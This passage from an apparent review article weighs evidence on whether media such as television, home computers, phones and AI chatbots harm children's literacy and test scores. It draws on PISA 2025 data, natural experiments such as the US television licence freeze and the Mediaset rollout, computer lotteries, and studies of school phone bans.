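| Medium and use | Who scored highest | Who scored lower |
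|---|---|---|
| Television (1982 synthesis) | Children watching about 10 hours a week | Those watching very little, and those watching far more |
| Devices for leisure at school (PISA 2025) | Pupils using them for up to an hour a day | Those using them for longer, and those not using them |
| AI "to help me learn" (PISA 2025) | Weekly users and non-users, about level | Daily users, and those using it twice a month or less |
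| AI to summarise or research (PISA 2025) | Non-users, then monthly to weekly users | Daily users, and those using it twice a year or less |

Such different activities probably produce similar curves partly because children who do most things in moderation may also do their homework on time. The curves do not rule out a real effect of heavy use, and some gaps in the device results are very large. Pupils who spent up to an hour a day on devices for leisure at school scored 72 points higher than those who spent five to seven hours, after adjustment for socio-economic profile. But a pupil who spends six hours of the school day on a phone is probably missing lessons as well as taking part in them badly, and may have given up on school before the heavy phone use began.

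Pupils who used AI a little did worse than those who never used it, whereas children who watched a little television did better than those who watched almost none. AI users' scores are lower for rare users, higher for moderate users and lower again for daily users, but if AI caused a loss of skill, the loss should grow with use. One explanation for the contrast with television is that most of the television surveys took place when watching was part of ordinary life, so a child who watched none was unusual, whereas a 15-year-old who avoids chatbots in 2025 may be a strong pupil who doesn't need them.

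Twenge and Haidt's objection to averaging different media also applies here. The OECD combines the four questions about AI into a single index of use. That index alone doesn't show that students who use AI weekly to help with learning score about the same as non-users, while those who use it for drafting score lower. A specification curve for the PISA data could show how much the result depends on which question the analyst picks, but it couldn't make up for the missing record of earlier attainment.

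### A reading decline that began before chatbots

Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and mathematics scores fell by 22. Much of this decline came too early for AI to have caused it. PISA did not find that AI "has led to a decline in multiple student skills", although Hong's article opens by saying it did.

PISA reading scores peaked around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. About half of the fall since 2015 had happened by the 2022 round, which most countries held months before ChatGPT's release. Schleicher compares PISA with PIRLS, an international reading test for children aged about nine or ten. Many of the children who took PIRLS in 2016 were old enough for PISA in 2022, and most of the falls in PISA reading scores had shown up earlier in PIRLS. So at least part of the problem seems to start in primary school or before. Pupils who took PISA in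 2025 were about 13 when ChatGPT came out and had learned to read years earlier. The OECD notes that PISA reflects everything pupils have learned by age 15, not the effect of one moment or policy.

AI could still have made the decline worse, since the second half of the fall took three years and the first half took seven. But science scores, on average across OECD countries, did not change significantly between 2022 and 2025, although pupils could use chatbots for science homework as easily as for any other. The fall in reading also has no simple relationship with how long schools closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pupils reported trying less hard on the 2025 test than on the previous two, and lower effort would reduce scores even if skills had not changed.

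The way pupils read has changed too. They answered quickly and wrongly in 9% of cases in 2025, nearly double the share in 2018, and scores fell most on tasks with long texts and several pieces of information. Schleicher suggests that skimming social media may be one cause. That is plausible, but the share of pupils who browse social networks for more than an hour a day rose over the same years as chatbot use, so their effects can't be separated from trends alone.

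Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among pupils from richer families and by only 4 among disadvantaged pupils. Of the score trends, this one best fits the hypothesis that AI displaces skill development, because advantaged pupils also use AI more often. However, these averages group pupils by family background, not by AI use.

Pupils also reported spending less time on homework, about 1.4 hours a day in 2025, down 11% from 2022. Chatbots may account for some of the drop, but schools may also have set less homework. PISA tested different pupils in each year, so it can't link a drop in a pupil's homework time to a change in that pupil's score.

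In some countries, PISA averages, like SAT averages, are affected by changes in who takes the test. Several poorer countries have brought many more teenagers into school, and the new pupils tend to score lower. To allow for this, the OECD also tracks the score reached by the top quarter of all 15-year-olds, in school or not. In Paraguay, average scores fell in at least one subject over the decade, but the top quarter's score stayed level in reading and rose in science and mathematics.

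Countries where pupils use AI more tend to have lower PISA science scores, and differences in use account for 16% of the differences in scores. But PISA scores varied widely between countries long before chatbots, and the OECD suggests that lower-performing countries may have adopted AI faster to help their pupils catch up. Among high-scoring countries, Singapore is one of the heavier users of AI, while Japan and Estonia use it less.

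Changes in scores are more informative because they compare each country with its own past. Schleicher lists nine countries and economies, besides Viet Nam, where more than 40% of pupils have AI draft their writing at least weekly. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores rose in five of them, by 20 points in the Philippines, 16 in Türkiye, 15 in the United Arab Emirates, 13 in Thailand and 5 in Saudi Arabia. They fell by 4 to 9 points in Mongolia, Singapore, the tested regions of Ukraine and Macao. All nine did better than the OECD average, which fell by 14 points. Scores in Japan, where pupils use AI least, fell by 13 points.

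If AI drafting were the main cause of the reading decline, these countries should have done worse than average. But the comparison doesn't show that AI helped them, because they differ from OECD countries in many other ways. In Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, the share of low-performing pupils had been shrinking over the past decade, so at least part of their improvement probably wasn't due to chatbots.

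## Natural experiments from the arrival of television

Television gave researchers a better way to measure displacement than score trends or surveys do. It reached some places years before others, often because of mountains or licensing rules, and the delay usually had little to do with how well local children read.

### Notel, Unitel and Multitel

In the summer of 1973, the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams heard of a Canadian town that had no television reception but would get it within a year. Her team called it Notel and chose two similar towns for comparison. Unitel received one channel, from the public broadcaster CBC, and Multitel received CBC and three American networks. The team tested children in all three towns before television reached Notel that November, and again two years later. Williams summarised the results in a paper in *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective*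 (Steinbring and Granzberg, 1980), and a book, *The Impact of Television*, followed in 1986.

By the second round, about 90% of people in Notel had a television set, and the typical resident watched 25 hours a week, the same as in the other two towns.

For his reading study, Raymond Corteen tested about 480 pupils one at a time. Each child read single words, short phrases and nonsense words from a device that controlled how long each item stayed visible. Children cannot recognise nonsense words from memory, so the test measured how fluently they turned letters into sounds. It did not measure how well they understood a story. Corteen tested pupils in grades 2, 3 and 8 before television came and different pupils in the same grades two years later. The clearest results came from the younger children.

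| Pupils | Notel compared with the other towns, before television | Two years after television arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 boys | Ahead | Level |
| Grade 2 girls | No difference linked to television | No difference linked to television |
| Grade 3 girls | Ahead | Behind |
| Grade 3 boys | Level | Behind |

Corteen also retested the original second and third graders, who were by then in grades 4 and 5. They had learned to read before television arrived, and he found no sign that it had weakened their skills. The third graders who did badly in the second round had been in first grade when television arrived. Williams concluded that television mainly affects children who are still learning to read.

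That is a plausible reading, but only the results for grade 2 boys fit it closely. If television had simply taken time from reading practice, Notel's children should have fallen to the level of children in the other towns, where people watched just as much. Instead, the third graders fell below it. Something else, such as a weak teacher or an unusually weak year group, may have lowered their scores. Corteen found no differences in how the three schools taught reading, but he could not assess individual teachers. Williams argued that differences between teachers would vary randomly across the towns and so would be unlikely to produce a sensible pattern.

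But only one town gained television, so the study has the same weakness as the comparison of Radiotown and Teletown, however many pupils Corteen tested.

On other tests, the arrival of television made no difference to vocabulary or spatial reasoning among pupils in grades 4 and 7. Before television, Notel's children were better than children in the other towns at thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a newspaper, but afterwards they were not. The person who tested them had the impression that many of their answers came from things they had tried in play. If so, the change would be a case of television displacing play rather than reading.

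Participation in community life changed more clearly. Williams and a colleague asked teenagers and adults which local activities and places they had taken part in during the previous year. Among the 481 people who answered in both rounds, the average fell from 65.3 to 50.2 in Notel and by 3.5 in each of the other towns. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore that television reduced participation by about 11.6, with the largest drop in sport.

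Fifteen years after television reached Notel, the evidence on reading was still thin, and a better test needed many more towns. In 1988 the psychologists Daniel Anderson and Patricia Collins reviewed the research for the US Education Department. As Walsh (1988) reported in *Key Beliefs About TV's Ill Effects Remain Unproven, Study Finds*, they concluded that many common beliefs about harm to reading and homework were wrong or unsupported, but that research on cognitive development remained scarce.

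### The licence freeze of 1948 to 1952

The spread of television in the United States created that test by accident. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, licensed commercial television in July 1941, but the Second World War then halted station construction. The FCC issued more than 100 new licences between 1946 and 1948. In September 1948 it froze licensing because stations in neighbouring areas were interfering with one another. Cities without a station had to wait until April 1952, when the FCC finished redrawing the map of where stations could operate.

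The freeze gave children of the same age very different early childhoods. A child born in 1948 in a city with a station could grow up with television from the start, while a child born that year in a city that waited until 1954 had none before the age of six. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2007), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro looked for effects of this difference in the 1965 Coleman Study, which tested more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12, most of them born in 1954, 1951 and 1948 respectively. All three grades took tests in mathematics, spatial reasoning, vocabulary and reading, and the older two also took one in general knowledge.

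Larger and richer markets tended to get television earlier, because the FCC gave priority to applications from larger markets and advertisers preferred richer ones. Markets that got television before or during the freeze had on average five times the population of those that got it later, and incomes per person were 24% higher. Directly comparing test scores in early and late cities would therefore mix the effect of television with the effects of income and city life.

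Gentzkow and Shapiro instead compared pupils of different ages within the same market. In cities where television arrived late, the sixth graders of 1965 had television throughout early childhood, while the twelfth graders had little or none. This difference in exposure was smaller in cities where television arrived early. If television harmed young children, sixth graders in late cities should do worse, compared with twelfth graders in the same city, than sixth graders in early cities.

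Gentzkow and Shapiro also had to measure how much television children had at home, since a station reached only families with a set. For each county, they added up the share of households with a television in each year from a child's age of two to six. If 10% of households had one when the child was two, and the share rose by a point a year to 14%, the child's expected exposure was 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12 + 0.13 + 0.14 = 0.6 years. But counties where more families chose to buy sets might differ in other ways, so they used only the part of exposure that the timing of a market's first station could predict. Economists call such an outside source of variation an instrument.

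### Two cities and two cohorts

Without the controls for population and income, the model amounts to this:

Average score = (effect per year × years of preschool television) + city effect + grade effect + chance

The city effect covers anything that raises or lowers every grade in a city, such as wealth. The grade effect covers anything that differs between grades everywhere. To remove both, subtract the older pupils' average from the younger pupils' in each city, and then subtract one city's gap from the other's:

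Effect per year = (score gap in late city − score gap in early city) ÷ (exposure gap in late city − exposure gap in early city)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Scores are in SDs above or below the national average for the grade.

| | Early city | Late city |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth graders: years of preschool television | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Twelfth graders: years of preschool television | 2.0 | 0.5 |
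| Exposure gap | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Sixth graders: average score | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Twelfth graders: average score | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Score gap | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The effect is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (3.0 − 2.0), a gain of 0.02 SD for each year of television. The early city's lead of about 0.2 SD in both grades came from its wealth, but someone who looked only at the top scores might credit it to television. If each year of television had lowered children's scores by 0.10 SD, the late city's sixth graders would have scored −0.17 instead of −0.05.

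The calculation depends on parallel trends. If the city that got television later had improved its primary schools in the late 1950s, for example, the improvement could hide harm from television.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, but Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for signs that it was wrong. They found no significant link between the exposure that station timing predicted and pupils' family backgrounds, and little sign of a link with teachers' characteristics or trends in school spending. Moving was another concern, because a pupil tested in one city might have grown up in another. About 72% of pupils reported spending most of their lives in the same locality, and the estimates were if anything more positive for those who had grown up in the same state.

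### No large loss from early American television

The preferred estimate, also used in the invented example, was a gain of about 0.02 SD in the average adolescent test score for each extra year of preschool television. It was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The more useful result was that Gentzkow and Shapiro could reject losses larger than about 0.03 SD per year, or about 0.3 points on a test with an SD of 10 points.

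The estimated gains were 0.06 SD a year in reading and 0.07 in general knowledge, both on the edge of statistical significance. The estimate for mathematics was a loss of 0.018 SD a year, well within the range of chance. In reading, the subject critics worried about most, the data ruled out a loss larger than about 0.004 SD a year. With five subjects, one or two borderline gains could easily be luck, so the results are much better evidence against harm than for a benefit.

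The limit is less reassuring if losses add up over several years. A loss of 0.03 SD for each of the five years from age two to six would total 0.15 SD, about two-thirds of the 0.22 SD that school pupils gained from practice tests in the pooled studies described earlier. But the estimates come from comparing cities where children's exposure differed by around one year. Ninth graders in late markets, for instance, had about 0.8 fewer years of preschool television than those in early ones. Multiplying by five assumes that each year has the same effect, which nobody has shown.

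Gentzkow and Shapiro compared their limit with the results of two American trials of preschool education for poor children. The Perry Preschool programme raised achievement in adolescence by about 0.25 SD per year of attendance, and the Abecedarian project raised it by 0.07 to 0.08 SD. The largest yearly loss from television consistent with Gentzkow and Shapiro's data is less than half the Abecedarian gain.

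Their design has a large gap because it cannot detect any harm television does at seven or eight by taking the place of reading while children are learning to decode words. By 1965 nearly everyone had television, and pupils from early and late cities were watching about the same amount. A twelfth grader from a late city had gone without it until the age of six and then watched for eleven years, so every cohort in the Coleman data would have suffered such harm equally. Notel's children seemed to lose ground at seven and eight, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

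The one sign of displacement was that pupils with more preschool television read slightly fewer books in the summer as adolescents, a result of borderline statistical significance. Time spent on homework did not fall. In an earlier version of the paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro also found no evidence of harm to school completion or later earnings, though these estimates were less precise.

### Which children gained

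For displacement, the differences between groups of children matter more than the average effect. A year of preschool television raised scores by about 0.04 SD for children whose mothers had not finished high school and by 0.01 SD for those whose mothers had. The gain was more than 0.05 SD for non-white pupils and less than 0.01 SD for white pupils. Gains in vocabulary, reading and general knowledge were also larger for children in homes where English was not the main language.

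Gentzkow and Shapiro thought these differences came from what children would otherwise have been doing. To test this, they used a survey question about how often someone had read to the pupil before the pupil started school. They predicted this from each pupil's background rather than using the answers directly, because television might have changed how much parents read and pupils might misremember. For each SD less of predicted reading, the effect of a year of television was 0.037 SD more positive. Among the tenth of children whose parents probably read to them least, a year of television raised scores by about 0.09 SD. Among those probably read to most, the estimates were negative on average but not distinguishable from zero.

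Displacement theory predicts this result, with gains for some children and losses for others. A child whose mother spoke little English may have heard more of it from *I Love Lucy* than from anyone at home. A child whose parents read aloud every evening had more to lose. One weakness of the evidence is that family background predicts many things besides whether parents read aloud. Educated parents might also have chosen different programmes or talked about them more. But those differences would probably have made television better for their children, which is the opposite of what the data show.

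### Commercial channels in Norway and Italy

Later natural experiments found harm. Cable television brought commercial channels to Norwegian municipalities at different times in the 1980s. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2017) used this uneven expansion in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* to compare children with more and less exposure. Greater exposure lowered young men's cognitive ability and made them less likely to finish high school. The effects were largest for boys exposed before or during primary school. Exposure did not affect whether women finished high school.

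A possible explanation is that television crowded out reading more for boys than for girls, as time-use data showed. This is one of the few studies to connect a displaced activity with a later loss of skill, but the link is indirect. Hernæs and colleagues did not track whether the individual boys who read less were the ones who later scored lower, and boys may also have watched different programmes from girls.

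Italy offers a sharper test of whether content matters. Italian law banned private broadcasting until 1976 and then allowed it only locally. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's network, later called Mediaset, grew by buying local stations. Its channels showed soap operas, action series, cartoons and quiz shows, with no news until 1991. The state broadcaster RAI already reached almost everyone and concentrated on news, current affairs and educational programmes. The comparison is therefore between children who had only public television and children who also had a network that showed only entertainment.

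In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) used the location, height and power of all 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset was running in 1985, when it reached about half of Italy's population. With engineering software, they calculated the signal strength in each of the country's roughly 8,100 municipalities. Signals tend to be stronger near cities, which differ from villages in many ways, so the researchers also calculated how strong each signal would have been without hills in the way, and compared only municipalities within the same local area. The remaining differences in signal came mostly from chance features of the terrain, such as a ridge that blocks the signal to one valley but not the next.

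People who had early access to Mediaset before the age of ten scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to join voluntary associations. Durante and colleagues were mainly studying voting, and they found that early access raised support for Berlusconi's party in 1994 by about one percentage point overall and by nearly ten points among those exposed as young children.

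The difference in exposure lasted only a few years, because Mediaset's signal reached 87% of the population by 1987 and 98% by the end of 1990. If a few extra years of soap operas and cartoons lowered adults' literacy, that is more alarming than the American result. However, Durante and colleagues had no data on who watched Mediaset in the early 1980s, so nobody can convert their signal strengths into hours of viewing. The literacy scores also date from long after childhood. Early viewers might have read less as children, or left school sooner and lost practice later.

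### Purchases in El Salvador and puppets in America

Robert Hornik (1978) followed secondary-school pupils in El Salvador over several school years as television spread there. He found that reading improved more slowly among those whose families had acquired a set. This evidence is weaker than the rest because families decided when to buy a set, and a family that spent its savings on one might already have been putting less into schooling. The study adds an age group and a poorer country that the American comparison leaves out.

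Television also helped some children. *Sesame Street*, which first aired in the United States in 1969, was designed to teach preschoolers letters and numbers. Some counties received it clearly and others barely at all, depending on the distance to a transmitter and the type of signal. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine used these differences in reception and compared children young enough to watch before starting school with those already in school when the programme began.

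Their main outcome was whether children were in the right grade for their age, a rough sign that they had not fallen behind. The economics blog econlife reports that the programme helped children from groups that had tended to fall behind, especially African American boys. Benefits later in life were less certain. Because schools decide who repeats a year, a child can stay on track without reading any better, so grade placement measures literacy less well than a test would.

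Content clearly matters, but a split between helpful educational programmes and harmful entertainment cannot fully explain these results. Early American television did no detectable harm on average, even though much of what children watched in the 1950s was light entertainment. In surveys from 1952 to 1954, primary-school pupils named *I Love Lucy* as their favourite programme.

### More of the same television

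The United Kingdom's switch from analogue to digital television almost completely separates the amount of television people watched from its content. The switch took place region by region between 2008 and 2012, and households that had five channels then had about 40. Nieto (2019), in *Television, Time Use and Academic Achievement*, reports that average viewing rose by 34 minutes a day, to about four and a quarter hours, while the mix of programmes people watched barely changed.

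The date of the switch depended on which transmitter served a postcode, so Nieto could compare schools that switched early with schools that switched later. He measured scores on the test that English pupils take at the end of primary school, at ten or eleven. After the switch, scores rose by 0.028 SD, and the gain lasted three years. Almost all of the gain came from schools that had been in the lower half of the score distribution.

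The viewing figure covers the whole population and compares the end of 2008 with the end of 2012, so children's viewing may have risen by more or less than 34 minutes. Nieto also calculates that an average day's viewing raises scores by 0.185 SD, but this estimate deserves little weight because it relies on the assumption that every half-hour of viewing helps as much as the last one. His data are also school averages, which vary less than pupils' scores, so the gain may be even smaller when measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores, as in other studies.

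Even a small gain is surprising, since half an hour more television a day should have done children some harm. Nieto looked for the reason in a survey of young people's activities. After the switch, children were less likely to drink alcohol or take part in similar activities, with the drop concentrated among ten- and eleven-year-olds, boys, poorer children and those who were not white British. Time spent on homework did not change. He concluded that an activity's effect depends on how it compares with the one it replaces, not on how educational it is in itself.

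### What decides whether television helps or harms

Nieto's conclusion fits the American pattern, and a simple formula expresses it:

Change in skill = hours moved × (skill gained per hour of television − skill gained per hour of the activity it replaced)

Suppose an hour of television is worth one unit of skill. A child who watches for 100 hours instead of listening to stories worth three units an hour ends up 200 units behind, while a child who would otherwise have been doing nothing much, worth zero, ends up 100 units ahead. Whether viewing helps or harms depends on whether the programme teaches more than the activity it replaces. *Sesame Street* could teach a poor child more than most of the other ways the child might spend an afternoon, while a Norwegian boy who gave up reading for commercial channels lost more than he gained.

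In the time records from Boston and western Canada, children mostly gave up radio, films, comics and play to watch television. Few of those hours built much literacy, so a small average effect on test scores is roughly what the formula predicts.

These studies relied on differences in television access that families did not choose, such as when a station opened or whether a ridge blocked the signal. That is hard to reproduce with AI because pupils choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot.

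For children under seven and the television of the 1950s, Gentzkow and Shapiro's limit rules out a large average loss about as firmly as any natural experiment can. This limit and the other studies of television's arrival don't isolate heavy viewers, because a signal reaches a whole town and the comparison averages over everyone in it. *Does television impair intellect?*, a 2007 blog digest of a review by Marie Evans Schmidt and Daniel Anderson, describes a study that does compare heavy and light viewers. It followed 330 German kindergartners and second graders between 1998 and 2001, using time diaries and repeated tests. By third grade, heavy viewers of entertainment television were between a year and a year and a half behind light viewers in reading.

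Reverse causation could explain much of that gap. Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to examine heavier viewing in their own data by using family background to predict how much each pupil watched. A year of preschool television raised scores by about 0.05 SD in the groups likely to watch more than average and had roughly no effect in the others. At least in 1965, the heaviest viewers were often the children with the least to give up by watching. Those estimates don't show how a child from a house full of books fared after watching five hours a day.

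## Natural experiments with computers, internet access and phones

Researchers could study television's effects by using the dates when transmitters opened, because each opening brought television to a whole town at once. Families got home computers whenever parents decided to buy one, so researchers had to find or create differences in access that didn't depend on parents' decisions.

### A lottery for home computers

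Fairlie and Robinson (2013) ran a randomized trial of free home computers, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*. They surveyed 7,337 pupils at 15 Californian middle and high schools, without telling them that their answers would decide who could get a computer. About a quarter had no computer at home, and 1,123 of these joined the trial, most of them in seventh or eighth grade. A lottery picked 559 to receive a refurbished computer in late autumn. The others got theirs at the end of the school year, after the tests.

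At follow-up, 81% of the winners said they had a computer at home, compared with 26% of the other group, where some families had bought one in the meantime. Winners used a computer for about 2.5 hours a week more than the other group, which averaged 4.2 hours. Roughly 0.8 of the extra hours went to schoolwork, 0.8 to games and 0.6 to social networking. Both groups did a little over two and a half hours of homework a week, so the extra gaming probably replaced something other than homework.

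The winners scored 0.05 SD lower in English (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.05) and 0.06 SD lower in mathematics (−0.16 to 0.04) on the state's spring tests, gaps that chance could easily explain. Course grades did not change either. The results were no different for pupils who had started the year with poor grades than for those with good ones.

Fairlie and Robinson describe their estimates as precise enough to rule out even modest effects. That is fair for the intention-to-treat effect, but the lottery raised reported computer ownership by only 55 percentage points, so the estimates are less precise for the effect of owning a computer. If the whole effect came from the extra owners, the bottom of the English range would be a loss of about 0.27 SD for each of them (0.15 ÷ 0.55). The largest loss consistent with the results is probably smaller than that, because many winners who reported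 having no computer did have one, and most of the computers in the other group arrived partway through the year. The trial could still have missed a loss several times larger than the 0.03 SD a year that Gentzkow and Shapiro ruled out for preschool television. It also ended about six months after the computers arrived, too soon to detect a harm that builds up slowly.

### A voucher cut-off in Romania

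The Romanian education ministry's Euro 200 programme offered poor families vouchers towards a computer, and gave out about 35,000 in 2008, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The programme ranked families by income and gave vouchers only to those below a cut-off. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) compared children on either side of the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Families just above and just below it are much alike, so a jump in children's results at that point probably comes from the voucher.

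Vouchers in Romania raised computer ownership by more than 50 percentage points, about as much as the Californian lottery did, but the Romanian children's school grades fell in mathematics, English and Romanian. Their scores rose on a test of computer skills and, according to a summary on VoxEU, on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test in which people complete visual patterns. Displacement predicts this mix of gains and losses if children practised some skills and neglected others. However, the evidence of a loss comes from teachers' grades, which can fall because a pupil stops handing in homework, before any test would show a loss of skill.

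The results most likely differ because the children used their computers differently. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, points out that most of the Romanian children played games on theirs and few did homework, and that home computers may have been more of a novelty in Romania. The Californian pupils split their extra computer time between schoolwork and entertainment, and most already used computers at school.

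In Romania, as Fairlie and Robinson describe the findings, grades fell less in families where parents had rules about homework, but rules about computer use made no difference. That makes sense if the harm comes from lost homework, since a homework rule protects homework time directly, while a child who isn't allowed to use the computer can still avoid homework in other ways.

However, Malamud and Pop-Eleches asked about rules only after the computers had arrived. If parents limited computer time because a child's grades were falling, the limits would look useless. Fairlie and Robinson avoided this problem by asking about family rules before the lottery. Among winners, children with a curfew increased their game-playing less than those without one, but they did no more homework and scored no higher on tests. Limits on television made no difference either. In a review of research on technology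 and learning, Malamud (2019) still argues that parents have an important role in supervising children's computer use. That is reasonable advice, but the evidence that rules prevent a loss of skill is weak.

### When families buy their own

Most earlier studies compared children whose families had bought a computer with children whose families had not. Fairlie and Robinson found no consensus among these studies. A few reported large gains, and almost as many reported losses.

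Selection can bias comparisons of children with and without home computers, because parents choose whether to buy one. In an earlier lottery, Fairlie studied 286 community-college students, mostly adults. National survey data suggested that a home computer helped such students nearly ten times as much as the lottery showed.

The lottery and voucher studies also measured the effect of a computer on different children, those whose parents had not bought one, perhaps because they could not afford it or saw little use for it. A family that buys a computer may also have a desk, a quiet room and a parent who can help with a spreadsheet. So the effect could differ between the two groups even if researchers measured it perfectly in both.

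*Scaling the Digital Divide* (Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez, 2014) dealt with part of the problem by comparing the same North Carolina pupils before and after they got a computer at home. It found modest but lasting losses in reading and mathematics. According to eSchool News' *Study questions digital divide efforts* (2010), the data covered more than 500,000 pupils in grades 5 to 8 between 2000 and 2005. Like Zavodny's comparison of teenagers with themselves, this method cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. If parents bought computers when they separated or moved house, the method would attribute any harm from the separation or move to the computer.

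Their evidence on high-speed internet is closer to the television studies. Internet companies connected different ZIP codes at different times, and families had little say over when their area got the service. The researchers used those dates and again linked the technology to lower scores. The comparison still depends on scores in different areas otherwise following parallel trends, which would fail if companies began with areas where schools were already changing. It also captures everything that high-speed internet brought to an area, including any effect on parents.

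The modest losses in North Carolina are consistent with the null result in California, whose confidence intervals include losses of up to about 0.15 SD. Vigdor and colleagues concluded that giving every home a computer and fast internet would widen achievement gaps. Overall, the evidence suggests that the home computers of the 2000s caused a small loss or none, and possibly larger harm where children used them mostly for games.

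### Social media and the missing reading test

There appears to be no clean test of whether social media weakens children's literacy. The best-known natural experiment uses the fact that American colleges got access to Facebook at different dates. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), cited in *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health and academic performance. But the study was mainly about mental health, and the students were young adults who had learned to read years earlier, so even a large effect on them would not show how a video feed affects a nine-year-old's reading.

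Phones spread so fast that researchers have not been able to compare children who happened to get them earlier or later. They have also lacked good data on phone use. Technology companies hold records of how long each child spends on their platforms, but the economist Thomas Kane, quoted in the Center for Education Policy Research's *Strict Cell Phone Bans Restore 1–2 Weeks of Student Learning Each Year*, points out that nobody has linked those records to pupils' schoolwork.

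A recent legal settlement may provide a natural experiment. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to limit minors' access outside school hours and to share data on pupils' use. Kane's research centre at Harvard wants states to record children's use before the limits begin and then track outcomes such as time spent reading. It warns that pupils could move to TikTok or YouTube. Instagram use would then fall without reducing total social media use, and researchers could wrongly conclude that cutting social media does nothing for reading. If the limits start everywhere on the same day, researchers will also have no unaffected group for comparison.

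### Taking phones away

Phone bans in schools show the effect of removing a medium rather than introducing one. The two effects may not be equal and opposite, because activities that a medium has displaced may not return when it is removed, as Mutz and colleagues argued about television. School bans also don't restrict phone use in the evening, when a phone is most likely to replace a book. They mainly show whether phones reduce pupils' learning during the school day.

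Allcott and colleagues review research from other countries, and the results conflict. In England, Beland and Murphy (2016) found that test scores rose after schools banned phones, particularly among lower-achieving pupils. Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) found no academic effect from similar bans in Sweden. In Norway, Abrahamsson (2026) found that bans in middle schools raised girls' grades and reduced bullying. Test scores also rose in studies of Spain and Rio de Janeiro. In Chile, classroom restrictions cut phone use only modestly, and scores did not measurably change.

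The Chilean result raises the question of how many pupils in each of these studies stopped using their phones. A null result might mean that phones do no harm, or that pupils kept using them secretly. Recent American research is more useful because it measures phone use as well as scores.

Florida passed the first statewide law on phones in schools in May 2023 (Figlio and Özek, 2026). It banned phones during lessons and let districts go further. One large urban district required pupils to keep phones silent and out of sight all day. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) compares schools in that district where phone activity had been high before the ban with schools where it had been low. If phones harm learning, the ban should help schools where phone activity had been high more.

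Disciplinary incidents rose at first. In the second year, test scores improved by about 0.6 percentile points according to Allcott and colleagues, or 1.1 according to AEI's *Do school cell phone bans actually make a difference*. Both gains are small, since one percentile point would move a middle-ranked pupil past one more child in every hundred.

NBER's *School Cell Phone Bans and Student Achievement* shows that scores across the district rose by more than that, and by nearly four percentile points on one test. The extra gain could be a general recovery unrelated to phones. But the study compares high-use and low-use schools that were all under the ban, so it cannot detect a benefit they shared. AEI suggests the true effect may therefore be larger.

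About half of the gain came from better attendance, so not all of it was a recovery of learning lost to phones. The ban's effect through better attention must have been even smaller than the total gain.

### Locked pouches

Two national studies in 2026 examined a stricter measure, in which pupils lock their phones in magnetic pouches when they arrive at school and unlock them when they leave. Both studies compared schools that adopted pouches with similar schools that did not, before and after the change. Matthew Gentzkow, who had studied the arrival of television, worked on the first. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) is the second.

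| | Allcott and colleagues | Burland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores compared | School averages in middle and high schools | Growth of 3.3 million individual pupils between autumn and spring |
| Phone activity at school, from location data | About 30% lower by the third year | About 20% lower |
| Staff reports of pupils using phones in class | Fell from 61% to 13% | Fell by 28 percentage points |
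| Effect on scores | −0.002 SD, with gains above about 0.008 SD ruled out | Gain of about 0.01 SD a year |
| Lower achievers | No gain in lower-scoring schools | No larger gain for pupils who started the year behind |

The location data probably understate the fall in pupils' phone use, because they include teachers' phones and can count phones left on inside pouches. The drop from 61% to 13% probably overstates the effect of the pouches. Teachers gave the earlier figure from memory, and the reported share also fell by 25 points in schools without pouches. Subtracting that leaves a drop of 23 points, close to the 28-point drop in the other study. By these measures, pouches stopped roughly a quarter of all pupils from using phones in class.

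If an average gain of 0.01 SD went entirely to that quarter of pupils, each would have gained about 0.04 SD a year. Allcott and colleagues similarly calculate from their upper limit that ending phone use completely would raise scores by no more than 0.04 SD, even if pouches cut use by only 20%. Both estimates assume that benefits grow in proportion to the fall in use. They would be too low if the pupils who still get round the pouches are the ones phones distract most.

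Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, a column in an education newspaper, puts the gain in the Harvard-led study more exactly at 0.0087 SD. She writes that she learned in graduate school to regard a gain ten times larger as quite small. Kane, one of the researchers, told her that pouches cost about $25 and so give better value than tutoring, which can cost thousands of dollars per pupil. His team also compares the gain with the slow pre-pandemic fall in American eighth-graders' scores, and 0.01 SD is substantial next to that decline of 0.016 SD a year in reading and 0.010 in mathematics.

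That comparison shows that a small yearly change can matter if it continues. It does not show that phones caused half of the decline, as the Harvard centre's press release suggests they may have. Locking phones away could make lessons calmer and raise scores even if something else had made them fall.

The two studies also differ on whether the gains accumulate. If pupils gained 0.0087 SD every year, they would be about 0.026 SD ahead after three years. Burland and colleagues found that faster growth seemed to continue beyond the first year, although few schools have had pouches for long. Allcott and colleagues found no accumulation, and their estimates for later years were slightly negative, within the range of chance. The results may differ partly because growth between autumn and spring doesn't include what pupils lose over the summer. School averages also include newcomers who have spent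 little time under the ban, which would hide some accumulation.

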